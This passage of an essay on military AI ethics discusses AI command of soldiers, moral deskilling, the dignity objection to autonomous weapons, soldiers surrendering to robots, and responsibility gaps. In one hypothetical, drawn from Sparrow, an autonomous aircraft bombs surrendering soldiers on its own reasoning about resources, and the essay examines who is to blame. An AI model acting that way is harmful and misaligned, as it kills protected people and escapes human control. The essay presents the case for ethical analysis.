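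They also think competition will push armies in this direction, because minotaurs will decide faster than centaurs and so defeat them. Eventually an AI general might command both people and robots. In 2023 they considered this a long-term prospect, because military simulations didn't represent weapons and terrain accurately enough for AI to learn generalship from them.

The war in Ukraine supports Sparrow and Henschke's argument only in part. Ground robots there already do much of the hauling that the pair expected to remain human work. But the robots have little autonomy and depend on human operators, so the result looks more like a centaur. This fits the point that rough ground is hard for software. Sparrow and Henschke admit that the contrast is overdrawn and depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. For example, a squad that follows an AI's instructions may have a human officer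 above it. That matters a great deal for the chain of command, but perhaps not much for a private who is told through a headset which house to enter next.

### Whether a machine should command people

Sparrow and Henschke think the military reasons for using minotaurs, teams in which AI directs soldiers, are also moral ones. The AI could stop soldiers from killing their own side by mistake and could save their lives by finding threats sooner. An army fighting for a just cause also has good moral reasons to want to win.

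One worry is that an AI general would use soldiers as cannon fodder. A good enough record in battle should answer the fear that it would waste lives, but some people object to a machine deciding to risk human lives at all, however well it does so. Sparrow and Henschke give two versions of this objection. On a Kantian view, people must never treat others merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers that respect. On a republican view, people are unfree when they are subject to arbitrary power, and a machine's power may always be arbitrary because the machine can't take part in giving and answering reasons.

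Sparrow and Henschke reply that human generals sometimes use soldiers as means too, that their power can also be arbitrary, and that soldiers consent to serve larger purposes when they enlist. They conclude that command by machines isn't very different ethically from command in general. They still sense that something would be wrong with it, because placing people under machines seems to express the idea that machines are more important, or at least better.

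*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* may explain this feeling. It describes the "unlimited liability" of soldiers, who accept that they may have to die and receive society's trust in return. A human general has made the same commitment as the soldiers they command, but an AI general has no life to risk. The difference is real, but a soldier's parents might still prefer the AI general if it lost half as many soldiers.

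Armies may never face a clear choice between a human commander and an AI one. Johnson (2024), in *The AI Commander*, calls the opposition between humans and autonomy a false dichotomy, but doubts that combining the two will solve every problem. Johnson argues that AI can't simply multiply a commander's powers while staying neutral, and will probably become a strategic actor in war, "whether by conscious choice or inadvertently". It seems more likely to happen inadvertently. At a headquarters, for example, software might draft three plans for a campaign while the staff write a fourth. If the software's plans did better in exercises for a year, the staff might stop writing their own. The general would still sign every order, but would choose only from plans the software had drafted.

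Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, also compares soldiers who overrate their AI to drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them. A commander with a brilliant AI adviser might similarly attempt riskier operations, and so lose some of the safety the adviser was meant to provide.

*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* argues that command should stay human because only people have moral agency and machines lack the judgement behind mercy and restraint. Its example of how to do this while still using machines is Australian gunners, who let a computer calculate their firing data but must check the result by hand against maps before they fire. The check takes time, however, and an army would be under pressure to skip such checks if its opponent did.

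### Moral deskilling

Keeping people in command does little good if they have lost the ability to judge. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, warn of moral deskilling, in which people's moral judgement decays because they no longer practise it. Both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, and they base their argument on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to notice what matters morally in a particular situation and decide how to act. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by exercising them, becoming brave by doing brave things. By the same logic, an officer who keeps deferring to software develops a habit of deferring.

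Unusually, the harm in this argument doesn't depend on the software being wrong. An officer who approves a year of sound recommendations may have wronged nobody, but could be less prepared for the first bad one, or for the enemy cutting the connection. Ringquist and Thompson add that the quick answer is always tempting, which they relate to Aristotle's idea of weakness of will.

The evidence for moral deskilling is indirect, because Ringquist and Thompson don't measure a decline in anyone's judgement. The best support comes from the "ironies of automation", the finding that automation can make work more efficient while eroding skills that people still need. Moral judgement might decay in the same way, and the loss would be harder to notice. A navigator who has forgotten how to read a map soon gets lost, but an officer whose sense of proportion has weakened may never notice, as long as the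 software keeps producing defensible answers. But officers also use moral judgement when they discipline a soldier or quarrel with a friend, so it may last longer than a technical skill they use only at work.

Some people expect machines to improve moral judgement. Alexander quotes Christian Brose, who argues in *The Kill Chain* that machines could take over technical tasks and so let more people "concentrate on the ethics of warfare than ever before". Whether people would do this depends on how armies use the time saved. In the Iran campaign, the United States seems to have used that time to strike more targets. It had also cut most of the staff whose job was to prevent civilian harm.

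A better reply is that machines can give officers practice. Software could present a trainee with more hard cases in a week than most officers meet in a year, including some in which the AI's advice is plausible but wrong. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* recommends such exercises, and drills in which officers plan with the AI switched off. It also warns that a simulation that rewards victory and ignores civilian deaths could make officers less sensitive to them. Ringquist and Thompson also want officers to learn to plan with and without AI. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both expect judgement to improve with practice. An army could test which side is right about its own officers by having them decide difficult cases unaided before and after a year of working with AI.

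### Moral entanglement

Scharre suggests that autonomous weapons would presumably spare some soldiers from moral injury by taking over the killing. Alexander, a US Navy officer, thinks he may be wrong, because people can become morally entangled with the machines they work with and feel responsible for what the machines do. If an autonomous weapon unlawfully killed civilians, the person who launched it might suffer much as if they had fired at the civilians themselves.

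Alexander draws partly on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that when a chimpanzee uses a stick to reach a banana, the chimpanzee and the stick reach it together, as a "collective". Alexander suggests that an operator and a weapon may form a collective too, so that the operator feels the weapon's acts as their own. Alexander cites the bomb-disposal operators' attachment to their robots as evidence of such a bond.

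That evidence may not carry over to autonomous weapons. Victoria Groom and colleagues, whom Alexander quotes, say that a robot can feel like part of the person steering it, whereas people respond to an autonomous robot much as they do to another person. A weapon that seems like another person is easier to blame. Johnson notes that people tend to make scapegoats of humanlike machines when something goes wrong, and the cadets in one experiment on machine advice said they felt less responsible when they worked with AI.

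Alexander's argument from moral luck is more convincing because it doesn't require any bond with the machine. Moral luck is the idea that people can be judged morally for things partly beyond their control. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people shouldn't blame the driver, but they would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. Someone who launched an autonomous weapon with proper care might well feel like that driver if it killed a family. Alexander adds the case of a company commander, who can't control what each Marine does in combat but may still carry the moral weight of a crime one of them commits.

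Alexander calls all this a "theoretical exploration" and says that the only relevant data come from drone crews, who still decide when to fire. The lorry driver knows about the child, but a weapon that attacks without a radio link sends nothing back, so the person who launched it may learn whom it killed only much later, or never. Alexander quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who writes that many troops who fight from a distance feel detached at the time and may not come to terms with what they did until long after their service, if ever. Medical records that stop when a soldier leaves the army would miss this delayed distress.

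The ethicist Jai Galliott, another of Alexander's sources, suggests that operators may suffer moral injury if a system limits their ability to make sure that it kills justly. For example, an operator might watch a weapon attack people they would have spared and be unable to stop it.

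## Whether being killed by a machine's decision violates dignity

The dignity argument is about the people a weapon kills, whereas moral injury harms the people who launch it. The argument's boldest claim is that an autonomous weapon can wrong even an enemy soldier whom the law allows its users to kill. Better software wouldn't answer this objection, because the objection would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person.

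### The argument

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Asaro (2012) starts from the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. Asaro argues that these duties oblige a person to interpret the situation and think about the lives at stake, so getting the right answer isn't enough to fulfil them. A commander may pass the authority to kill to a subordinate, who then shares the responsibility, but not to a machine, which can't be responsible for anything. Asaro compares this with a court, where a computer shouldn't replace the judge however good its verdicts are, because the accused has a right to appeal to human reason.

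Heyns, a lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) that machines shouldn't have the power to target people, even if they can do it properly, because a machine doesn't understand the importance of a life or what it means to end one. The people who program and activate the weapon do understand, but they decide in advance and in the abstract. Heyns likens this to a mandatory death penalty, which stops the judge from considering whether a particular prisoner should die.

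Neither author sets the argument out in numbered steps, but the version they share goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to kill a person unless someone who grasps what it means to take a life has considered whether to kill them.
2. A machine can't grasp what it means to take a life.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, no human being has considered whether to kill that person.
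4. So the attack wrongs that person, even if the law allows soldiers to kill them.

The main replies leave the second premise alone. The third is easy to overlook, but much of the dispute turns on it.

Dignity here means a person's claim to be treated as someone who matters in their own right, not as an object to be used or removed. Sharkey (2018) notes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that some critics object to basing the case against autonomous weapons on dignity. According to Heyns, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights recognises a right to dignity, but the European Convention on Human Rights does not.

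The dignity argument is probably easier to make about policing than about war. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns calling the use of unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", and adds that some states have since taken up this reasoning in talks about weapons. Police officers may normally shoot only someone who poses an immediate threat, so they have to consider that person. Soldiers may attack enemy soldiers simply for being enemy soldiers, so it is less obvious that each of them has a claim to individual consideration.

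### People as entries in a system

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, add a historical argument about killing governed by calculation, classification and efficiency. In the Boer War, British forces swept the country in drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting enemy bodies, and anyone in a conical hat could become a potential enemy. An intelligence source said that people later hunted by American drones became "just a 'selector'", the term for an identifier such as a phone number, and that analysts stopped using their names. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but they say explicitly that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide.

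Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons weaken restraint by intensifying three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified in mass killings. An authority approves the violence, routine leaves people few chances to question it, and dehumanisation removes the victims from moral concern. In their account, operators of autonomous weapons defer to software that seems cleverer than they are, programmers and commanders each do a small part of the work, and the target appears as a pattern in data. They think this also diminishes the people who run the system, who stop making their own judgments.

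The history is good evidence that people can lose restraint when they work in a system built around categories and counts. But people did the killing in all these cases, and many of them could see their victims. Much of the harm in Vietnam came from rewarding deaths, and Ukraine's points for confirmed kills carry a similar risk whether or not the drones are autonomous. So the history supports a general warning about how armies organise killing more than a special objection to autonomous weapons.

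Renic and Schwarz also argue that the wrong to dignity lies in how the target is selected, since a missile does the same damage to a body whoever or whatever selects it. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that these weapons rely on algorithms that "reduce people to data points". Yet soldiers have always killed by category, and a sniper who shoots a man for his uniform may know nothing else about him. A soldier at least knows he is wearing a uniform and what it means. Someone whom software rates as a fighter from his phone records and the way he walks, like the man with the fishing rod, doesn't know the rating exists and can't dispute it. The complaint is therefore much stronger against software that scores suspected fighters than against software that recognises tanks.

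### Whether the weapon is only a tool

Shells and mines don't understand killing. If the first premise required weapons to understand what they do, it would rule out almost every weapon, so it has to be about the people who use them. Defenders of autonomous weapons say that these weapons also have such a person, the officer who launches them. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, quoted by Renic and Schwarz, disputes the third premise by saying that these weapons "do not 'decide' at all" and simply carry out rules that people have programmed.

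In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow supports a ban but concedes much of this reply. Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war an attacker must treat the victim as a person, which preserves some relation between the two. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know who is there, and a mine kills whoever happens to trigger it. If the relation can survive the use of those weapons, it can presumably survive the launch of a robot. *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Ethics & International Affairs) includes his example of an American weapon that was essentially a tethered torpedo, released when its sensors detected a submarine. Anyone who thinks that weapon chose whom to kill must accept that autonomous weapons have existed for a long time.

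Sparrow points out that the comparison with older weapons may simply make people more uneasy about mines. Many states have already banned anti-personnel mines. Sparrow adds that the more a weapon's advocates praise its ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that the weapon just transmits an officer's intention.

Whether the tool reply succeeds seems to depend on how much the officer leaves to the weapon. Heyns would probably accept a weapon that enters a building to kill one commander, if a person has identified the commander and the attack follows soon after launch, because somebody has then considered killing that man. The operators in the reported test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar chose only a stretch of front, but that isn't very different from shelling the same ground. A weapon that searched for targets across a whole district for days would be much further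 from anything its operator had considered. So the third premise is true of some autonomous weapons and false of others, and the argument can't show that all of them violate dignity.

### Whether victims would rather live

Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers kill ten civilians in every hundred strikes and autonomous weapons would kill six. People who live nearby might well prefer the machines, and it would be strange to tell them that their dignity required soldiers to carry out the strikes. This reply is aimed at the first premise, because even if it matters that a person considers the decision to kill, staying alive may matter more.

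Sparrow discusses a real case of this kind, though the drones had human pilots. The historian Brian Williams argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone attacks on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, which destroyed far more. Sparrow answers that civilians who did nothing to cause a conflict and must choose between two threats haven't freely consented to either. He is right, and their preference gives nobody permission to attack, but it is still good evidence of what would be better for them.

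Heyns answers that human rights aren't only about how many lives are saved. States may not torture people even when it would save lives, and Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have allowed the defence minister to order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because of the dignity of those on board. These analogies work quite well for an enemy soldier, who would suffer the indignity so that other people could live, but less well for the villager. The villager would be among the people the machine was more likely to spare, and can reasonably value a longer life over more careful deliberation about whether to kill them.

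So the reply seems to succeed for bystanders. It doesn't refute the lawful target's claim, but that claim has to be very strong to outweigh the lives of four civilians, and Heyns doesn't show that it is. Heyns also worries that, in the longer term, people will work less hard to prevent wars if machines do the killing. This may be the more serious objection, although it is a prediction about politics and doesn't depend on anyone's dignity.

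Leonard Kahn (2022) rejects the first premise more directly. In a paper reprinted in Lucas, Syse and colleagues' *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (2023), Kahn proposes that an attack in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, doesn't target non-combatants and minimises incidental harm to them. A machine would meet this standard if it acted as a responsible combatant would, regardless of what it understood. Kahn leaves open whether any machine can do so. An advantage of the standard is that people could test a weapon against it. But Heyns's complaint is about the enemy soldier, and only military necessity, of Kahn's four conditions, protects him. Anyone who thinks respect depends partly on the attacker's state of mind will also find the standard incomplete.

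### Arkin's case for machines without fear or anger

Arkin claims that robots could behave better than soldiers, partly because designers can leave out the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgment. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a person wouldn't. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack it classed as unlawful. His claim doesn't require robots to understand killing, so it is another challenge to the first premise. If machines spared more innocent people, understanding might matter less than that premise assumes.

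Heyns fairly presents the case for autonomous weapons. In his example, a soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter shoots out of fear, whereas a ground robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. Heyns also calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low". Renic and Schwarz, who oppose autonomous weapons, cite research that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan to human misidentification.

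Asaro replies that armies can have most of these benefits without handing the decision to a machine. Remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, which removes much of their fear. If software could tell civilians from combatants better than people can, it could advise a person who kept the final say. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, reaches a similar view from experience. In 2009 Ramos commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but still wants a person to decide in close combat, where the enemy hides among civilians.

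The adviser solution works only if a person can receive the advice and act on it in time, which jamming can prevent. It also brings back the problem of automation bias.

Sparrow thinks Arkin's case is strongest where there are few civilians to hit by mistake, as in attacks on submarines, aircraft or tanks within a defined area, and weakest in cities. But Sparrow doubts that it is enough for machines to do better than soldiers. An army couldn't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. That seems right about negligence, but if an army had chosen the most reliable method available, some of the remaining deaths would look more like accidents.

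Arkin's case doesn't refute the first premise, but it shows that keeping to that premise might mean more civilian deaths. His case is still mostly a claim about what machines could do. Public reports of autonomous attacks in Ukraine describe what the drones hit or may have hit, but don't measure whom they spared.

### Whether public revulsion settles the matter

Because the tool reply partly succeeds, Sparrow falls back on a different argument. What counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no further suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Surveys have found strong public hostility to robots allowed to kill, and Sparrow takes this revulsion to show that people regard such killing as profoundly disrespectful. Using the weapons would then be disrespectful in much the same way as mutilating a corpse, even if an officer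 were fully responsible for each launch.

Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, accepts that widespread revulsion at these weapons may give armies some reason to avoid them, but thinks the reason is fairly weak. Dean distinguishes symbolic respect for people's attitudes from a deeper respect for persons, which can override it. Dean takes Sparrow to mean that using the weapons would disrespect the people who feel revulsion, but Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* argues that using the weapons disrespects the enemy, and treats the public's revulsion as evidence of this.

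Dean's point about weight still holds despite this difference. An army gives up almost nothing by leaving corpses alone, but if autonomous weapons really did kill fewer civilians, avoiding them to express respect would mean more civilian deaths. Conventions also change, and people who get used to these weapons may stop finding them disgusting. Sparrow admits that an argument from convention is weaker than critics of the weapons would like.

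### Mercy and rage

According to Heyns, an attack in war must pass two barriers. It must be lawful, and a human being must think it warranted in the particular case. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came across a damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down could have earned him a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. An autonomous weapon removes the second barrier, so it might kill people whom a soldier could lawfully have killed but would have spared.

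Pity probably restrains soldiers most when they can see the victim, aren't in immediate danger and feel free to refuse. The Ukrainian pilot Havinskyi could see the wounded man he killed and thought it wrong to finish him off, but he was under orders. Other feelings push soldiers towards cruelty, as hatred pushed Yehor, the company commander who had lost his best friend.

Removing emotion would remove both mercy and rage. Renic and Schwarz argue that Arkin and others on his side of the debate concentrate on crimes driven by strong emotion and overlook those in which people kill methodically and without much hatred. A machine without emotion won't avenge a dead friend, but it won't refuse to take part in a massacre either. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, partly because atrocities leave bodies and sometimes lead to trials, while a soldier's decision not to shoot usually leaves no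 record.

Armies could program some restraint into a weapon, for instance by forbidding it to attack anyone carrying a stretcher, even where the law might allow it. The weapon would follow that rule however angry its crew was. This would save some of the people whom soldiers now spare out of mercy. But such rules would not help in situations nobody had foreseen, and Heyns suspects that demand in the weapons market will push designers to build weapons that use all the force the law permits.

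A recent proposal for a "humanity criterion" would make humanity a test of whether armed forces may use AI in war, and would treat AI as a tool for applying human judgement. It gives emotions an important place in military decisions, so to be useful it would have to protect the emotions that restrain soldiers without protecting those that lead to atrocities. One way to do this would be to ask whether anyone can still call off a lawful attack. A drone would pass if its pilot could steer it away until the last second, but if it attacked in radio silence it would fail from the moment its link ended.

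Heyns's claim about hope is less convincing. He says that people in a world with autonomous weapons would lose even the hope of appealing to an enemy's humanity, though he concedes that in modern war they often have no real chance to. A soldier under an artillery barrage, for example, can't appeal to anyone. The loss of hope matters most at close range, where an appeal might work.

### Surrendering to a robot

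The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering, even if it was lawful to attack them a minute earlier. In January 2026 a video appeared to show three Russian soldiers, one of them covered in blood, walking out of a building with their arms raised towards a Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun. *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) identifies the robot as a Droid TW, which uses AI to spot targets, and says that a separate drone seemed to be watching the men. Soha's *Ukraine tung vũ khí đáng sợ*, citing Forbes, says this wasn't the first surrender to a ground robot but was apparently the first on video. An executive at DevDroid, the manufacturer, said there had been others, but Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”* adds that the executive suspected Ukrainian soldiers had been nearby.

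Ukraine made a much larger claim in October 2026. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 soldiers with the help of robots dropped behind Russian lines and "Trojan" armoured carriers full of explosives. The figure is Ukraine's own and covers the whole operation, so it doesn't show how many soldiers surrendered to a machine.

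These soldiers were surrendering to the people who controlled the robots. Ukraine's Third Army Corps operated the one in the January video by remote control, according to Telegrafi's *Momenti kur ushtarët rusë të frikësuar i dorëzohen robotit ukrainas*, and Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) describes the ground robots in the October operation as remote-controlled too. Russians have also surrendered to aerial drones, some by holding written messages up to the camera, which helps only if somebody reads them.

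So a machine between two enemies doesn't by itself rule out an appeal, and may even make one more likely to succeed. The DevDroid executive pointed out that a man who pretends to surrender might attack the soldiers who approach him or set off a grenade. If a robot approaches instead, the worst he can do is destroy it. An operator who isn't in danger can wait to see what he does. Arkin hoped autonomous robots would offer this advantage, and here remote control provided it, much as Asaro said it could.

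Without an operator, software would have to recognise the surrender. Developers could presumably train it on raised arms and white flags, but a badly wounded man may not be able to lift his arms. Sparrow thinks recognising people who are too badly hurt to fight is a profound problem, even in a limited area. One suggestion is a "surrender beacon" that would signal a weapon to hold its fire, but Sparrow thinks this is more practical for military equipment than for individual soldiers.

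An army could also program its robots to accept every apparent surrender, since it would lose only a robot if the surrender was false. Enemy soldiers would then learn to raise their hands whenever a robot appeared, and the army would be tempted to tighten the rule. Even a weapon that recognised a genuine surrender would need some way to act on it. A small attack drone can't guard a prisoner, but if it has a pilot, the pilot can use it to lead him towards friendly lines or call for someone to collect him.

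### Whether one human approval is enough

The third premise can still be true when software nominates a target and a person approves the attack. It seems false because someone who grasps what killing means has taken part, but the premise is about whether anyone considered killing the victim, and a person can approve an attack without doing that.

Asaro therefore thinks a human decision-maker is necessary but not sufficient, because the person also needs training, good information and enough time to deliberate, and must be accountable for the result. Someone who confirms targets as they stream down a screen "may be no better than an automaton". Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, gives the example of a fighter pilot whose drones produce a list of targets during combat. The pilot might easily fail to notice that the software had tagged a civilian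 aircraft as a threat. Enemark adds that a pilot who trusts the software only because there is no time for anything else isn't exercising real control.

The two main advocates of the dignity argument disagree about how often a person must decide. Asaro asks for an informed human decision in every use of force. Heyns wants deliberation somewhere in the process but not for every shot, and suggests that programming the weapon beforehand might be enough if people kept a real power to override it. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *The Ethical and Legal Case against Autonomy in Weapons Systems* that some moral arguments against autonomous weapons support particularly restrictive readings of human control. Heyns's comparison with the mandatory death penalty seems to be one of these arguments. A programmer who has never seen the battlefield is in the same position as the legislature that wrote the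 penalty, so the required deliberation would have to come entirely from the people able to override the weapon.

The attention required can't mean knowing each victim as an individual, or the argument would rule out artillery. A reasonable minimum would be that whoever approves an attack knows that people will probably die, roughly who they are and why they are lawful targets. That person should also have some evidence besides the software's recommendation, be free to refuse, and have reason to think the facts will still hold when the weapon arrives. An officer who approves an attack on eight soldiers in a trench can meet this standard with a recent picture and a few minutes' thought, without learning anyone's name. An officer who lets a weapon attack anyone with a rifle in a district for the next six hours doesn't meet it, because the officer hasn't considered anyone in particular.

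Many human decisions would fail the same test. American officials say people made the final decisions in the Iran campaign, yet nobody seems to have considered the children in the school at Minab. The dignity argument therefore counts against careless human approval as well as autonomous weapons. Asaro accepts this and says armies shouldn't lower their standard for lethal decisions just because they can degrade human performance to a machine's level.

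Schwarz argues in *On the new demise of ethics* that a system dehumanises someone as soon as it identifies them as a target, so later approval comes too late to prevent this. That seems too strong, since the officer who walked down to the bridge and found a fishing rod gave the man everything that mattered to him. Still, Schwarz sensibly advises the people involved to get used to thinking of humans as humans, not as objects on an interface. This advice conflicts with proposals to protect operators by hiding disturbing images from them.

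## Who is responsible when a mixed team does wrong

Investigators usually know whom to charge when a soldier shoots a prisoner, but if a team of people and machines wrongly kills someone, several people may each have contributed a little. Philosophers have mostly worried that nobody will be held responsible for such a death. The better-documented danger is that the person nearest the machine will be held responsible, even if they could have done little to prevent it.

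### Sparrow's argument by elimination

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an uncrewed aircraft, guided by sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and it hasn't malfunctioned or misread the scene. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when the aircraft does it. If nobody can fairly be blamed, there is a responsibility gap.

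The gap matters to Sparrow because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. An army that kills without anyone answering for it treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The gap also matters practically, because courts can't deter war crimes if they can't identify a culprit.

Sparrow considers the programmers first. They are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

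The commander who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. In 2007 Sparrow thought this was the right way to treat existing weapons. But advocates of autonomous weapons say the weapons will choose targets well, and Sparrow argues that the more a weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to punish an officer for its choice.

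Sparrow thinks people could hold the machine itself responsible only if they could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that might move others to pity. Scrapping the aircraft therefore wouldn't count as punishment. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in this way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

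Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but can't be held fully responsible for what they do. Blaming the commander anyway may mean punishing someone unfairly, but it would wrong the dead to hold nobody responsible. Sparrow concludes that using the weapons at all would be unethical.

### What a commander answers for

The comparison with child soldiers also suggests a reply: a commander could be responsible for sending a machine that might bomb prisoners without being responsible for the machine's choice to do it. Recruiting young children to fight is itself a war crime, so the adults who send them into battle are guilty of something even if they didn't choose the victims. Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases someone will obviously be responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows.

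In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), written for a US defence institute, Filler makes the same point with the example of a Navy captain. If her ship has a negligent collision while she is asleep, she loses her command, because responsibility comes with authority. The example makes the case look a little easier than it is. Losing a command is a professional penalty for running a ship badly, but Sparrow is asking about a war crime, for which a court could imprison the officer. Imprisoning someone for an act they neither ordered nor expected is much harder to justify.

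Filler argues more convincingly that commanders must not use a system unless they can reliably foresee how it will behave where they mean to use it. A commander who knew that the aircraft might bomb surrendering soldiers, and sent it without precautions, was reckless. One who never considered what it might do was negligent. Someone is at fault unless the commander had good reason to trust the weapon and it then did something that no careful person would have expected. Leveringhaus likewise concludes that the main problem with autonomous weapons at present is that they are unpredictable.

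Sparrow could accept all this and still think the remaining cases matter. His condition allows for blameless accidents and rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. So the dispute depends partly on how often a well-tested weapon would surprise a careful commander, which a definition of responsibility can't settle.

A commander can be morally at fault and still be hard to convict. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a machine can't form criminal intent, and that the delay between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the machine would do. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers military commanders who "should have known" about their subordinates' crimes, but it isn't obvious that a machine can commit a crime. Oimann and Salatino (2024), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, conclude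 that command responsibility is sound in theory and that its problems in practice, though troubling, aren't reason enough for courts to abandon it.

### Whether an institution can answer instead

A state can be responsible even when no individual is. International law treats the conduct of a state's armed forces as the state's own, whether a person or a program carried out the attack. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states answer for the harm autonomous weapons cause, with no need to prove that any individual had criminal intent. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation. Nobody would go to prison, but the relatives of the dead would get money and perhaps an explanation, which is part of what Sparrow thinks they are owed.

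Whether an army can be morally as well as legally responsible is more contested. One objection is that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame. The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt builds on, argues that armies should count as moral agents because the way they are organised shapes what their members can do. An army can also change its rules after a wrongful killing, which may do more to protect the next potential victims than an individual's remorse. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), from the US Naval Academy, similarly proposes a collective and political form of responsibility.

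When a mixed team does wrong, responsibility may be shared so widely that nobody is held to account. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, warns that responsibility already spreads thinly across designers, operators and policymakers, and proposes making named people answerable for particular duties. That seems a necessary part of any institutional response, because an army that accepts blame collectively can easily leave the same officers in charge of the same rules.

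### Whether the gap is rare or already familiar

Oimann sorts philosophers by whether they think the responsibility gap exists, whether it is new and whether anyone can solve it. The case that the problem is old is fairly strong. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that much of the debate repeats older disputes about responsibility, including how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. People also already accept that a careful driver isn't to blame when a wheel comes off without warning.

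The gap also seems to be rare so far. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubts that the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, because people had chosen so much beforehand. Sparrow compares it with the Harpy, an older Israeli weapon that circles until someone turns on an air-defence radar and then dives on the radar. If the investigators' account is right, there is no gap here, because those who aimed the drone at a petrol station in a city should be held responsible for the deaths, whatever its software did in the last few seconds.

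None of the attacks reported from Ukraine resembles the one by Sparrow's aircraft, which understands that the soldiers are surrendering and kills them anyway. But Sparrow noted in 2007 that a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. A pilot who shoots down an aircraft that software wrongly displayed as hostile has made that decision, but had little chance of making a better one. Cases like this are probably much more common, and they leave an army with a person it can blame.

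### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In 2019 the researcher M. C. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person absorbs the blame for a failure they didn't fully control. Devitt's main example is a civilian one, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept changing how it classified her, and the car sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before it hit her. Uber had made the safety system less sensitive because its alerts distracted the test drivers, and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

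The Uber test driver was looking at her phone. In Devitt's account, the law placed all the liability on her and none on Uber. She was partly at fault because a driver who was watching the road could have stopped the car. But Uber had given her a monitoring job of a kind that people are known to do badly. British naval radar operators, for example, missed more and more signals as their watches went on. Uber had also removed the second person from the car, and could have expected the remaining one to stop paying attention sooner or later.

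Devitt's military example is the American attack on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with penalties ranging from removal from command to counselling and retraining. They included the aircrew and the special-forces team on the ground, but also a general, so blame didn't fall only on those at the bottom. The attack better illustrates another problem Devitt mentions, which is that Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and, despite the punishments, never got an answer.

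### Bad, mad and cooked

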